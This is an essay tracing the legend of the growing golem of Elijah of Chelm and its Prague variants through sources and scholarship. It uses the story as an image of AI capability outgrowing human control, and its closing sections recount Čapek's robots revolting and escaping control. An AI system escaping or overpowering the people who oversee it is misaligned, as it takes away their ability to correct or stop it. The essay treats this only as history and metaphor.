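# The golem that grows beyond its maker's reach, as an image of AI capability outrunning control

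## What is a golem, and what happens in the story of the one that grows?

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a human figure of clay or earth brought to life with letters or names of God. In the best-known story of a golem that grows, a Polish rabbi called Elijah makes one to do his housework. It has the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead, and it lives as long as the word is there. It starts out very small but gets a little taller and stronger every day, until the household is afraid of it. Elijah can turn it back into clay by rubbing out the first letter, alef, which leaves *met*, "dead". But he waits until he can no longer reach the forehead, so he orders the golem to take off his boots. When it bends down, he wipes away the letter, and the clay falls on him and crushes him.

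Christoph Arnold, a German Christian poet, told this story in a letter to the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil, who printed it in 1674. Cathy Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, a history of the figure from Jewish mysticism to AI, calls Arnold's letter the template for the most prominent versions people tell today. Jakob Grimm published a short retelling in 1808 that includes the boots. The early versions differ on many points, including whether the rabbi dies, but the problem in this one is the simple physical one of whether a man's hand can reach a forehead. "Reach" can also mean, more generally, a maker's ability to stop or correct what he has made.

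### The word, Adam, and Rava's silent man

The word *golem* occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the speaker says that God's eyes saw *golmi*, "my unformed limbs". *Sacred Realms*, a collection of texts from the online Jewish library Sefaria, gives the dictionary definitions "embryo" and "a rolled up, shapeless mass". Gershom Scholem, the twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, traces the later meanings in *Golem*, an encyclopedia entry available online at the Jewish Virtual Library. The rabbis of the Talmud, the compilation of Jewish law and legend from late antiquity, used the word for anything unformed or imperfect, and philosophers used it for matter without form.

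The first golem in the Talmud is Adam. In the Steinsaltz Center's Hebrew-English *Sanhedrin Daf 38b*, one rabbi divides the day of Adam's creation into twelve hours. God gathers the dust in the first hour, and in the second it becomes a golem, which the translator renders as "an undefined figure". The limbs stretch out in the third hour, the soul arrives in the fourth, and Adam stands up in the fifth. A golem here is a stage in the making of a human being, when the body does not yet have a soul.

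Adam is also enormous. On the same page of the Talmud, another rabbi teaches that he stretched from one end of the world to the other until he sinned, when God laid a hand on him and made him smaller. A rabbinic commentary in Sefaria's *The Golem* links Adam's size to his unformed state and cites the verse from Psalm 139 as proof. The idea of a gigantic golem is therefore much older than the story of Elijah's clay servant. But Adam does not grow to his great size, and God can easily reach him.

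Later in the same tractate, at Sanhedrin 65b, human beings try to create life themselves. The sage Rava argues that righteous people could create a world if they wished, and that only their sins separate them from God. In the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava then creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and concludes that one of his colleagues must have made him. He tells the man to return to his dust. Two other rabbis study a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve, and each time this produces a calf, which they eat.

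The word *golem* is not in the passage about Rava's man, although some English translators add it. Later tradition took mostly his silence from the story. A rabbi writing in 1560 held that a person with the right knowledge can make a new creature, but only God can give it speech. Scholem reports the usual reason, that a golem has no intellectual soul, but notes that some authorities disagreed and said a golem could talk. The story also ends differently from Elijah's, since Zeira undoes the man with one spoken sentence, without having to touch him.

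### A ritual with no practical use

The "Book of Creation" is called *Sefer Yetzirah* in Hebrew. Scholars disagree on whether the surviving book of that name is the one the Talmud mentions. The surviving book is short and cryptic, and describes God creating everything by combining the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet in pairs. If order does not count, there are 22 × 21 ÷ 2 = 231 pairs, and the book refers to 231 "gates" of knowledge. Some readers in medieval France and Germany took the book as a manual for creating living things in the same way.

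Sefaria's *What is a Golem?*, another collection of texts in translation, summarizes the procedure of Eleazar of Worms, a German rabbi who died in 1238:

1. Study *Sefer Yetzirah* with a partner for three years.
2. Gather fresh soil from a mountain and knead it in running water.
3. Shape the soil into a human figure.
4. Walk around the figure, rapidly reciting the 231 pairs of letters with each of the vowels and with names of God. Each pair belongs to a part of the body.

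According to Scholem, the participants undid the work by walking the other way and saying the combinations in reverse, and the figure sank back. Eleazar belonged to the Hasidei Ashkenaz, a movement of Jewish pietists in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Germany. Their writings are the first to use *golem* as the fixed name for a creature of this kind.

Scholem, in the Jewish Virtual Library entry, finds no mention in any early source of a practical benefit from making a golem. For the mystics, it was an ecstatic experience at the end of a long course of study, and it showed how far the students had come. A story in a twelfth-century commentary on *Sefer Yetzirah* illustrates the lack of practical purpose. Sages created a calf by contemplating the book, but when they wanted to eat it, they forgot everything they had learned. In *Golems and God*, Moshe Idel says the mystic wanted a taste of the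 creative experience while still recognizing God as the superior creator.

The ritual's dangers came from performing it incorrectly rather than from the golem itself. Abraham Abulafia, a thirteenth-century Kabbalist (a mystic in the main esoteric tradition of Judaism), warned that a reciter who mispronounced the letter for a limb would have his own limb displaced.

Other writers worried that the procedure might work too well. In a text from around 1200, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Sira study *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years and make a man. On his forehead are the words "The LORD God is truth". The man uses a knife in his hand to scrape the alef off *emet* ("truth"), leaving *met* ("dead"). Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why. The man answers with a parable about an architect who taught two pupils his secrets. The pupils set up on their own and undercut his prices, and the public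 forgot him. The man says people will now claim that there is no God in the world except Jeremiah and Sira. He then tells them to get rid of him by writing the alphabets backwards on the earth they used, and they do.

This is an early appearance of the *emet* and *met* device. *Emet*, or truth, had a special standing because the Talmud calls it the seal of God. The device works differently here than in Elijah's house. The created man erases the alef himself, as a rebuke to his makers, and the erasure doesn't stop him from delivering a parable and a set of instructions. It is only in other legends that a maker ends a golem's life by erasing the alef.

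### When the golem went to work

Scholem dates the first legends of a golem that serves its maker to the fifteenth century, among German Jews. By the seventeenth, they had spread so widely that the scholar Joseph Solomon Delmedigo described them as "told by all". Idel dates the change later, arguing that nobody stressed the practical side of golem-making before the legends of the seventeenth century. Both could be right if servant stories circulated for a while before anyone emphasized the golem's usefulness. On either view, the servant golem appears some two hundred years or more after Eleazar of Worms.

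The origin of these stories is harder to settle. Gantt Gurley and Edan Dekel, who have traced the legend for more than two decades, place it in the region of Poland and at least as far back as the seventeenth century, according to the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*. Gelbin is more doubtful that it began in Yiddish folk culture. She thinks the secular golem tales come at least partly from Christian German authors, some of them hostile, and that Jewish writers then reclaimed them. Early in the seventeenth century, for example, the convert Samuel Brenz reportedly attributed golems to Jewish sorcery. Arnold's claim that Jews customarily made themselves clay servants is an outsider's report and isn't evidence of what Polish Jews did.

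The golem's change from ritual figure to servant still matters for its growth. Mystics who return their figure to dust at the end of the rite give it no time to become anything else. A servant is useful only while the word that animates it stays in place, so its master has a reason to leave the word there another day.

### Elijah of Chelm

The rabbi in the story was a real person, Elijah, son of Aaron Judah, who was rabbi of Chelm, a town in what is now eastern Poland, and died in 1583. People called him a *baal shem*, "master of the name", a title for a man believed to heal and work wonders using the names of God.

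Beyond that there is very little. The historian Shnayer Leiman (2007), in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, singles out a 1564 ruling in which Elijah and a group of eminent rabbis, including Solomon Luria, allowed an *agunah* (a wife whom Jewish law still bound to an absent husband) to remarry. Elijah was also an ancestor of Jacob Emden, a prominent eighteenth-century rabbi who wrote down the family's own account of the golem, in which Elijah survives with a scarred face. Emden and his father, Zevi Hirsch Ashkenazi, also considered whether a golem could count toward the ten men required for public prayer, and ruled that it could not.

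Sources from Elijah's own time show that he existed, but the ones that give him a golem come from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011), a post on the Jewish history blog On the Main Line, points out that Arnold's letter appeared less than a century after Elijah lived. That is early for a legend, but the letter still came ninety-one years after his death.

Later writers also confused Elijah of Chelm with other people. An eighteenth-century chronicler merged him with Elijah Loanz of Worms, another *baal shem*, who had studied under Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague. Leiman distinguishes the two men by their fathers' names and their burial places, one in Chelm and the other in Worms, and adds that no one has suggested that Loanz made a golem. As far as anyone knows, Elijah of Chelm never went to Prague.

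Rabbi Loew of Prague is the best-known maker of a golem, but his story is later than that of Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm, and has no basis in Loew's life. Scholem thinks storytellers moved the legend from Elijah to Loew, apparently in the second half of the eighteenth century. He also connects the first legends of a golem that grows from day to day with Elijah, so Elijah's trouble resembles the worry about AI more than Loew's does.

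### The terms of the comparison

Gurley expects people to keep reshaping the golem legend, and he names the rapid development of artificial intelligence as a likely subject for new legends. Judging how well the golem compares to AI requires a few technical terms. An AI *model* is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its *parameters*. *Training* sets those numbers by running the model on huge amounts of text or on practice tasks and adjusting the parameters a little at a time toward better results. *Capability* is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. *Scaling* means making models more capable by using more computation, more data and more parameters. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. *Control* is people's ability to direct, check, correct and stop an AI system.

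In the comparison, the golem's height stands for capability and the rabbi's reach stands for control. Anyone who uses the story as a picture of AI also takes on its premises, which may fit AI in some respects and not in others. The golem grows without anyone deciding that it should. Everyone in the house can see how tall it is, and the rabbi's reach never changes. There is only one rabbi, who made the golem himself and is the only person it falls on.

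## What do the early versions say, and which of them have the golem grow?

Elijah's golem grows in Christoph Arnold's letter of 1674, in the account that Elijah's descendant Jacob Emden wrote in the eighteenth century, and in the German retellings that derive from Arnold's letter. It doesn't grow in a short report by an anonymous Polish kabbalist, which may be older than all of these, or in the legal ruling where Emden's father mentions it. The writers also disagree about where the word was, why Elijah removed it, and what happened to him when he did, and only the Christian writers say the clay crushed him.

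### Arnold's letter

Wagenseil printed the letter in *Sota*, his 1674 edition of the part of the Mishnah (the law code at the core of the Talmud) that deals with a wife suspected of adultery. The golem is unrelated to that subject but comes up in the notes Arnold had sent him.

Arnold first describes what he takes to be a general custom among Polish Jews. In the English translation in Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem*, they say certain prayers, shape a man out of clay, and speak the explicit name of God over him. The clay man can't talk, but he understands speech. He does all kinds of housework and may not leave the house. Once he has outgrown everyone in the house and become a threat to them, they "quickly erase" the alef on his forehead.

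In Arnold's telling, every golem grows, and the families that keep one normally destroy it in time. He then presents Elijah's golem as the case that went wrong. Elijah is sitting on a bench when the golem bends down to his shoes, and the whole weight of the mud falls on him. Arnold doesn't explain why Elijah waited so long or accuse him of carelessness.

Modern summaries of Arnold's story disagree about where the word *emet* was. Gelbin puts it on an amulet, which the rabbi can no longer easily take off the golem. *On the Main Line*, which posted the passage from the 1674 printing, puts it on the forehead, as do the Culture.pl translation and Grimm's retelling of Arnold. The forehead is therefore much better supported. A hanging label appears in another version of the legend, the kabbalist's report.

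Some smaller details also changed between languages. In Grimm, the makers observe *Fasttage*, days of fasting, before they make the golem. The English translation has "feast days" instead, and Gelbin has them make the golem after their religious festivals. Fasting seems the likelier preparation for a ritual that uses the name of God. Culture.pl has shoes where Grimm and most later versions have boots.

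### The kabbalist's "certain reason"

The anonymous kabbalist says he heard his story "in a certain and explicit way" from several respectable people. In the story, Rabbi Eliyahu, the master of the name, who lived close to the kabbalist's own time, made a creature out of matter and form. It did hard work for him for a long time. The word *emet* hung from its neck until Eliyahu took it off "for a certain reason", and the creature turned to dust.

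In this story, *golem* is the Hebrew word for "matter" and is paired with the word for "form", as a philosopher would pair them, so the kabbalist may not be using it as the name for this kind of creature. He doesn't mention growth, a frightened household, a trick or an injury.

The "certain reason" could be anything, including growth. The kabbalist either knew the reason and kept it to himself, or knew only that there had been one. The long period of service is weak evidence against growth. A servant that got bigger and stronger every day would soon have become unmanageable, but Arnold doesn't say how fast his golems grow.

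How much the missing growth matters depends on when the kabbalist wrote, which modern accounts put at either about 1630–1650 or about 1730–1750. If the earlier date is right, his is the oldest surviving account of Elijah's golem, and the growth first appears a generation later, in a letter by Arnold, a Christian. If the later date is right, Arnold's account is the oldest, and the kabbalist's shows only that a Polish Jew could still tell the story without the growth.

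The two date ranges, 1630–1650 and 1730–1750, are exactly a hundred years apart, which looks more like a copying error than a scholarly disagreement. The earlier range fits better with the kabbalist's description of Elijah, who died in 1583, as a man close to his own time. Someone writing 47 to 67 years after Elijah's death could have spoken to people whose parents had known him, while someone writing 147 to 167 years after it would hardly have described him that way. A later writer could have copied the phrase from an older manuscript, so this doesn't prove the earlier date, but 1630–1650 is the better guess.

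Even then, the golem's growth may have been part of the legend before 1650. The kabbalist wrote a few lines about a story that several people had told him, and other people may have been telling it differently. But given the earlier date, the growth isn't part of the oldest written form of the legend.

### What Elijah's descendants told

Zevi Hirsch Ashkenazi, Emden's father, mentions the golem of his ancestor Elijah of Chelm in a responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a legal question. In this responsum, number 93 in the collection he published in 1712, he rules that a golem can't count toward the ten men needed for public prayer. He cites two men made by means of *Sefer Yetzirah*, one by Rava and the other, according to witnesses, by Elijah.

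He considers the argument that a golem can be one of the ten needed for communal prayer because the handiwork of righteous people counts as their offspring. He decides that it can't, because Rabbi Zeira returned Rava's man to dust and would not have destroyed someone who could have been one of the ten.

The size of a golem does not affect this argument, so Ashkenazi had no reason to mention growth, and we can infer very little from his silence. The responsum is still useful because Ashkenazi, who had no interest in making Jews look like sorcerers, took it as common knowledge that people credited Elijah with a golem.

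Emden wrote down a fuller version, dated to 1748, which he says he heard from his father. Elijah sees the golem keep growing and fears it will destroy the world. As he pulls the name of God from its forehead, the golem injures him, leaving a scar on his face, and then falls apart into dust.

The golem endangers the people in the house in Arnold's letter and the whole world in Emden's account. Yet Emden's Elijah is harmed far less than the maker in Arnold's letter, because he acts while he can still reach the golem's forehead and doesn't need the trick with the boots. Emden's account also lacks the wordplay on *emet* and *met*, as the historian Hillel Kieval notes on Culture.pl, since Elijah removes a divine name rather than rubbing out a letter.

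Modern retellings of Emden disagree about how Elijah got hurt. In Gelbin's summary the golem slaps him. On Culture.pl, the golem's collapse leaves him cut and bruised, which is an accident rather than an act of resistance. Emden's own version is closer to the slap, because the golem injures Elijah while he is still removing the name. Arnold's golem never resists, and collapses while taking off its master's shoes as he ordered.

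The family tradition is older than 1748, but nobody can say by how much. Culture.pl dates the telling to around 1700, which can't be exact, because Emden was then about three. Ashkenazi died in 1718, when his son Emden was about twenty-one, so Emden must have heard the story by then. Ashkenazi was a boy or a young man when Wagenseil printed Arnold's letter. There is no record of when he learned the story, but he could easily have heard it from relatives before he could have read it in a Christian book.

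### Schudt, Grimm and the careless maker

In 1714 the Christian Orientalist Johann Jakob Schudt retold the story in German in a large work on Jewish curiosities. According to Gelbin, he followed earlier Christian writings, again named the Polish rabbi Elias as the maker, and treated the golem as sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". His version is therefore not independent evidence of what Polish Jews said. He matters because the German Romantics adopted much of his attitude and, in Gelbin's view, modern scholarship still relies on his account of where the golem stories came from.

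Jakob Grimm's 1808 version is a single paragraph in the *Zeitung für Einsiedler* ("Newspaper for Hermits"), a short-lived journal of the Heidelberg Romantics. Most of it follows Arnold closely, including the silent servant, the daily growth and the word on the forehead.

Grimm's story about the one golem that got too big differs from Arnold's in two ways. Grimm leaves out Elijah, writing only that this once happened to "one man", and at the end the clay falls on "the Jew". Grimm also explains the delay. The man let his golem keep growing *aus Sorglosigkeit*, out of carelessness, until he could no longer reach its forehead, and then, in great fear, he thought of the boots.

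Grimm's version attributes the golem's growth to carelessness, but the available translation of Arnold's does not. A modern summary in which the rabbi carelessly lets the golem grow therefore follows Grimm, even if it cites the letter of 1674. Grimm may have added the word himself or found it in one of the German retellings that came between the two.

The table compares the accounts, apart from Schudt's, which he put together from earlier Christian ones.

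| Account | Does the golem grow? | Where is the name? | Why does the maker remove it? | What happens to the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold, 1674 | Yes, every day | *Emet* on the forehead | The golem is a threat to the household | The clay crushes him |
| Polish kabbalist, about 1630–1650 or 1730–1750 | No mention | *Emet* hanging from the neck | "For a certain reason" | No mention |
| Ashkenazi, 1712 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
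| Emden, 1748 | Yes, larger and larger | Name of God on the forehead | He fears for the world | The golem scars his face |
| Grimm, 1808 | Yes, every day | *Emet* on the forehead | The household fears the golem | The clay crushes him |

### How much of this is Jewish tradition?

Arnold, Schudt and Grimm were Christians writing about Jews, and for a long time their versions were the ones people read, which is why Gelbin doubts that the story has a Yiddish folk origin.

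The setting of Grimm's paragraph supports her. The poet Achim von Arnim, who edited the *Zeitung für Einsiedler*, later helped to found a dining club that excluded Jews and Jewish converts to Christianity. Wälchli (2011) explains in *Körper ohne Seelen* that Arnim printed the golem next to a passage by the philosopher Johann Georg Hamann about God creating man in his own image. Hamann held that human beings lost their visible likeness to God when Adam sinned. Beside that passage, the golem looks like a failed attempt to make such an image again. Arnim also used the golem to represent *Verlagspoesie*, "publishers' poetry", which he contrasted with holy poetry.

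Four years later, in 1812, Arnim's novella *Isabella of Egypt* gave German readers a golem that had very little to do with Jewish accounts of golems. A learned Jew from Poland, working at a fair, makes a double of Isabella, whom the future emperor Charles V loves, and Charles mistakes the double for her. Gelbin describes this golem as oversexed and deceitful, the image of her greedy Jewish maker. Wälchli objects that Arnim judges the golem by a doctrine about images of God that is foreign to Judaism, so his golem is really a Christian one.

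But this doesn't mean that Christians invented the growing golem, since the kabbalist and Ashkenazi show that Jews also told of a golem made by Elijah of Chelm. Kieval, on Culture.pl, writes that stories of pious people creating life seem to have been most common in Poland, and that from the seventeenth century the golem in them was a danger as well as a servant. If he is right about the date, the golem became dangerous in the legend only after Elijah had died.

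Emden is the important Jewish witness to the golem's growth, and his account is probably independent of Arnold's Christian one. He wrote seventy-four years after Wagenseil printed Arnold's letter, so he or his father could have taken the growth from a Christian book. But they would have had to leave out the boots, the bench and the play on *emet* and *met*, which are the most memorable parts of Arnold's version. A separate family tradition is a simpler explanation.

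The crushing is much less well attested. Ludewig (2022), in *grandiose Gebärde der Legende*, treats death and injury as alternative endings to one Chelm legend, which circulated in several versions and translations from the second half of the seventeenth century. None of the Jewish accounts in the table ends with the maker's death. Arnold, however, attributes this ending to the Jews of Poland ("they say"), and he may have been reporting accurately.

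Elijah's descendants had reason to prefer the ending in which he survived with a scar, as did a Christian who regarded golem-making as sorcery to prefer the one in which he died of it. Without a source from Elijah's own time, we can't tell which ending came first.

The growth may also have come from a Slavic folktale, usually called "The Clay Boy", in which a lonely old couple make a child out of clay. He comes to life and doesn't stop growing. He eats all their food, then their animals, then the couple, and goes on through the village until a goat smashes him. Jews in Poland lived among people who told such stories, and a tale could have passed in either direction. But the surviving versions were collected much later, so they can't show that the growth started there. The clay boy also grows by eating, whereas neither Arnold nor Emden mentions the golem eating or explains where its extra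 clay comes from.

### The Prague golem and the forgotten Sabbath

In the 1830s and 1840s, Jewish authors writing in German made Rabbi Loew of Prague the golem's new maker and changed how the golem goes wrong. The best-known version, by the Bohemian Jewish physician and folklorist Leopold Weisel, appeared in *Sippurim*, Wolf Pascheles's collection of Prague Jewish tales, which Gelbin dates to 1846 and others to 1847. Ludewig finds the main idea earlier, in Berthold Auerbach's 1837 novel *Spinoza*.

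In this version Rabbi Loew's golem works during the week. Because it has to rest on the Sabbath, he turns it back into clay every Friday evening by taking a parchment with God's name on it out of the golem's head or mouth. One Friday he forgets. The congregation is already at prayer when the golem begins to rage, and Loew barely stops it from destroying the ghetto. He takes out the name and never puts it back. The remains lie in the attic of the Old-New Synagogue.

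The Prague golem doesn't grow. It is equally dangerous every Friday, and a weekly routine keeps everyone safe until the one time it fails. Even then, Loew can still reach the name and remove it, whereas the golem in Arnold's letter becomes harder to stop each day. Gelbin points out that Weisel's rabbi comes to no harm. Weisel calls the rabbi a skilled mechanic and the golem his automaton, which Gelbin takes as a sign of Enlightenment confidence in reason and technical progress.

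The parchment also replaces the letter on the forehead. In the Jewish Virtual Library entry, Scholem connects the golem legend with earlier stories, common in Italy from the tenth century, in which someone revives a corpse by putting the name of God in its mouth or on its arm, and removing the name kills it again. The Prague golem works the same way. Loew doesn't have to turn one word into another, and he can put the name back after the Sabbath, so he can stop and restart his golem as often as he likes. Arnold's and Emden's makers remove the word once, to be rid of the golem for good.

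Ludewig quotes the writer Arnold Zweig's explanation of why a golem would become violent when someone forgets to switch it off. According to Zweig, the golem's power and the law of the Sabbath both come from God, and the power breaks out in a frenzy of resistance when the golem's master would make it break that law. On this reading, the golem rages because it is working on the Sabbath, and its size is irrelevant.

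According to Culture.pl, Rabbi Dovid Yafa made a golem in 1800 in Drahichyn, in today's Belarus, to do the chores that Jewish law forbids on the Sabbath, such as lighting the stoves in winter. He gave the orders a day early so that he wouldn't break the law himself. One week he made a mistake in the order, and by carrying it out the golem started a fire that burned down the whole town. This story is an isolated variant, and the golem doesn't grow in it.

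### When did the golem move to Prague?

Scholars disagree about when the legend became attached to Loew. Scholem tentatively dates the move to the second half of the eighteenth century. According to Culture.pl, other scholars put the legend's arrival in Prague by the middle of that century and suggest that Hasidim, followers of a Jewish revival movement from eastern Europe, brought it there. Edan Dekel and Gantt Gurley, in their 2013 study of the Prague legend, date the connection with Loew to the early nineteenth century. They focus on 1834 to 1847, when a surprising number of writers took it up.

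No written source supports an earlier connection between Loew and a golem. According to *Golem Revival*, an article from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, no golem appears in Loew's own works or in those of his contemporaries and disciples. A 1718 biography of Loew doesn't mention one either. Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a rabbi who lived in Prague in the eighteenth century and died in 1805, wrote about golems and named Elijah of Chelm and an earlier Prague rabbi, Avigdor Kara, as makers of them, but he said nothing about Loew. His silence is the strongest evidence, because he should have known the story if people in Prague had been telling it for long.

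Some Orthodox Jews still maintain that Loew made a golem. Seforim Blog's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (2010) describes how a rabbi in Brooklyn publicly denied it, partly because no early Jewish book records it, and how an anonymous notice answered him with six "proofs". The notice first objects that nobody should expect a sixteenth-century Jewish book to describe such a thing. This objection has some merit, since no source from Elijah's lifetime credits him with a golem either. But over the following two centuries Jewish writers openly mentioned Elijah's golem, in a work of law as well as in family history, and they could have mentioned Loew's too.

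Scholem's date and Dekel and Gurley's are compatible if Scholem means the spoken legend and they mean the written one. People in Prague could have told the story for some decades before the first printed evidence of it, in 1834, and Dekel and Gurley think a shadowy oral legend lay behind the texts of the 1830s. But Scholem's date is an inference about unrecorded conversations, and Weil doesn't mention the legend, which makes a date much before the end of the eighteenth century unlikely.

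Grimm's 1808 paragraph doesn't help date the legend's move from Chelm to Prague. He wrote only of Polish Jews and seems not to have known of a golem in Prague, but he was repeating an account from 1674 and wasn't collecting stories in Bohemia. His version may still have made the move easier, because his golem belongs to no one in particular, and a reader who knew the story only from Grimm had no reason to connect it with Chelm.

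The Prague golem changed again in 1909, when Yudl Rosenberg, an Orthodox rabbi in Warsaw, published a book of stories about Loew and his golem. According to NEH, he passed it off as an old manuscript he had discovered because his community looked down on fiction. Earlier golems had done domestic work. Rosenberg's golem protects the Jews of Prague against the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes. Scholem calls that connection entirely a modern literary invention. When the accusations stop, Loew decides he no longer needs the golem, and he and two helpers go up to the attic and reverse the ritual that brought it to life. In this version, the golem never outgrows its maker or runs wild on a forgotten Sabbath.

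## What has the growth been taken to mean, from Jewish scholarship to AI?

None of the early storytellers explains why the golem grows. Arnold and Grimm treat growth as something clay servants do, and in Emden's account Elijah notices it happening. Among modern scholars, Scholem attributes the growth to the earth that makes up the golem's body, while Gábor Ambrus, who works on theology and culture at Charles University in Prague, attributes it to the name of God that brings the clay to life. Writers on science and computers have mostly kept the golem but described something other than its body as growing.

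### The power of the earth

Scholem's Jewish Virtual Library entry connects the later legend with the homunculus, the artificial man of the alchemist Paracelsus, but treats the golem that grows from day to day as new. With this golem, he writes, the "unrestrained power of the elements" enters the legend and can cause havoc. The mystics returned their golem to dust at once, so it had no time to develop such a power. Scholem calls its purpose "purely psychic" in a passage that Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* quotes.

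Scholem made the argument at more length in *The Idea of the Golem*, an essay that began as a lecture in 1953. Its German title refers to the golem's "telluric" connections, meaning its connections with the earth. Scholem links the golem's growth to the rabbinic legend that Adam's body was gigantic before it shrank. Elijah's golem starts small and grows, as if the earth in it were trying to get back to Adam's original size.

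The rabbinic sources give this some support. In the legend the Jewish Encyclopedia cites, Adam was a giant while he was still a golem, lying on his back. In another, God showed Adam all the generations to come while Adam was still a body without a soul. Scholem takes this as a hint that the golem had a hidden power of sight that came from the earth. The kabbalist Moses Cordovero, a contemporary of Elijah, thought that a human maker could give a golem "vitality" but not life, spirit or a soul. Such a golem could get stronger without understanding any more than it did on its first day. Arnold's golem fits this description, since it still takes off its master's shoes when it is big enough to kill him.

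The argument's weakness is that Scholem has to make the connection himself, since none of the early accounts of Elijah's golem mentions Adam's size. Adam's size also meant something different. In a medieval text from the German pietists, translated by Idel, Adam had a great stature (perhaps "the size of the world", though the Hebrew is garbled) while he did God's will and lost it when he disobeyed. The same passage mentions righteous people who used *Sefer Yetzirah* to make a man, but its writer doesn't suggest that this man was big.

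In that text, great size was a reward for obedience. Elijah's golem is perfectly obedient, and its size makes it dangerous. If the people who first told of its growth were thinking of Adam, they gave his size the opposite meaning. Scholem's reading fits Emden's version best, because Emden's Elijah fears for the whole world. It fits Arnold's letter less well, because the golem there threatens one household and the only force of nature is the weight of the mud.

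### God's name and the maker's authority

Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, starts from the fact that the golem became dangerous only after it became a servant. He rejects the obvious explanation that work gave the golem a mind and a will of its own, because the golem of the legends never intends anything, including harm. He also rejects another obvious explanation, that the golem punishes its maker for arrogance. He had suggested this in an earlier essay but now finds it implausible, because the tradition describes the makers as exceptionally pious men.

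Ambrus's own explanation is that people began to use the name of God to get housework done, where the mystics had used it to come close to God. Doing human jobs made the golem more like a person, but its silent obedience made it seem less than one. Ambrus thinks that using the divine name to run such a creature inevitably led to its monstrous growth and its master's death. He compares this to Nietzsche's "death of God", which he takes to mean that God loses his role in a culture when people take over the work of creation.

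Emden's account suits this reading better than the letter by Arnold that Ambrus relies on, since Emden puts the name of God itself on the golem's forehead. But other golem legends are a problem for this reading. Rabbi Loew's golem also does chores by the power of God's name, and it stays the same size. The Polish kabbalist's golem worked hard for years, and the kabbalist mentions no growth. Using the name for work therefore can't be enough to make a golem grow. Ambrus's theological interpretation of the Chelm story doesn't explain why that golem grows when others don't.

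Gurley and Dekel put more of the blame on the maker. According to the University of Oregon, they read the Prague legend as a community's worry about one person having too much power. The rabbi imitates God's act of creation when he animates clay with a name that nobody is supposed to speak or write. Gurley considers this an unforgivable overreach and compares the legend to Chaucer's "The Pardoner's Tale", which warns about corrupt clergy.

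Ambrus and Gurley disagree about whether the tradition condemns golem-making. Rava's statement in the Talmud that the righteous could create a world if they wished supports Ambrus. Still, people can admire a rabbi and be nervous about what he can do. The bigger problem with applying Gurley's reading to Elijah is that it concerns a version of the story in which the golem doesn't grow. Elijah doesn't use his golem to rule over anyone, and nobody in Arnold's letter complains that the rabbi has become too powerful.

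The fear of a maker's authority is much clearer in the older story of Jeremiah and his son, where the man they create warns that people will worship them instead of God. Idel thinks this warning came from an Arabic tradition, or that the two share an earlier source. In the *Nabatean Agriculture*, a book from around the tenth century, a sorcerer makes a man, and the king forbids him to make another in case it corrupts the faith of the masses, and tells him to do something useful for them instead. The danger here is that the maker's reputation will grow too large, rather than the creature.

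### Growth that needs food

The sorcerer's man in the Arabic book could open and close his eyes but couldn't speak or think. He survived for a year without eating, which astonished the sorcerer. Elijah's golem doesn't seem to eat either, but it grows.

The Slavic Clay Boy, who eats his way through his parents' house and then the village, is a more ordinary monster. His story belongs to a widespread family of folktales about a greedy creature that swallows everyone it meets until something breaks it open. In some of them, the people inside walk out alive. The growth in these tales is easy to interpret because its cause is obvious. A childless couple wished for a child and got one who wants everything they have.

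The golem differs from the Clay Boy in ways that matter for the comparison with AI. The Clay Boy does no work, so his parents have no reason to keep him except that they love him or can't stop him. Elijah's golem does useful work every day that it grows, and its growth uses up nothing of the household's, so there is no supply to cut off. Someone could in principle have locked the pantry against the Clay Boy, but Elijah can stop the golem only by reaching the word on its forehead. The Clay Boy is also destroyed by an outsider, a goat that charges at him without needing to know a secret or reach a particular spot.

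Scaling an AI model takes more computation and data, so in this respect it looks more like the Clay Boy's growth than the golem's.

### What grows when the golem becomes a machine?

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot". In an interview that Gelbin quotes, Čapek later described the robot as "the Golem made flesh by mass production". His robots are workers that revolt and kill their masters, but no single robot grows. A factory keeps making more of them, and people keep giving them more kinds of work, including fighting wars, until the robots no longer need people. Čapek said that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands". In the play, this happens because the robots become so numerous and people depend on them so much, and reaching one robot's forehead would not restore control.

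The mathematician Norbert Wiener put the golem in the title of his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, though Ambrus points out that he mentions it at most twice in the text. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines, living things and societies. He was interested in machines that learn games such as checkers, because they change with experience and can make moves their designers didn't foresee. He expected people to use similar machines in business and war.

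Wiener's main warning doesn't depend on the machine growing, even by learning. He compared automatic machines to the magic in old tales that grants wishes literally, so that a person who forgets to mention a condition regrets the wish. A machine could carry out an order this way before it had learned anything. Elijah's order to take off his boots also had a result he didn't want, but a small golem could have carried it out without hurting him.

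A year later, in 1965, Scholem gave the speech at the naming of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. He called the computer the Golem of Rehovoth. According to Gelbin, he argued that the old golem and the new one rested on the same idea. The kabbalists had worked with the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while the computer needed only 0 and 1, which he called progress. He ended by asking the golem and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world, the same outcome Emden's Elijah had feared.

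*The Maharal's Robot*, a National Library of Israel article about the speech, adds sudden growth to the legend of Rabbi Loew. When Loew forgot to put his golem to rest before the Sabbath, it "suddenly grew in size" and flew into a rage. This version combines the Prague and Chelm stories but loses the most useful part of the Chelm one, in which the golem grew day by day and Elijah had time to act while he could still reach it. Loew had no warning because his golem grew in a single evening.

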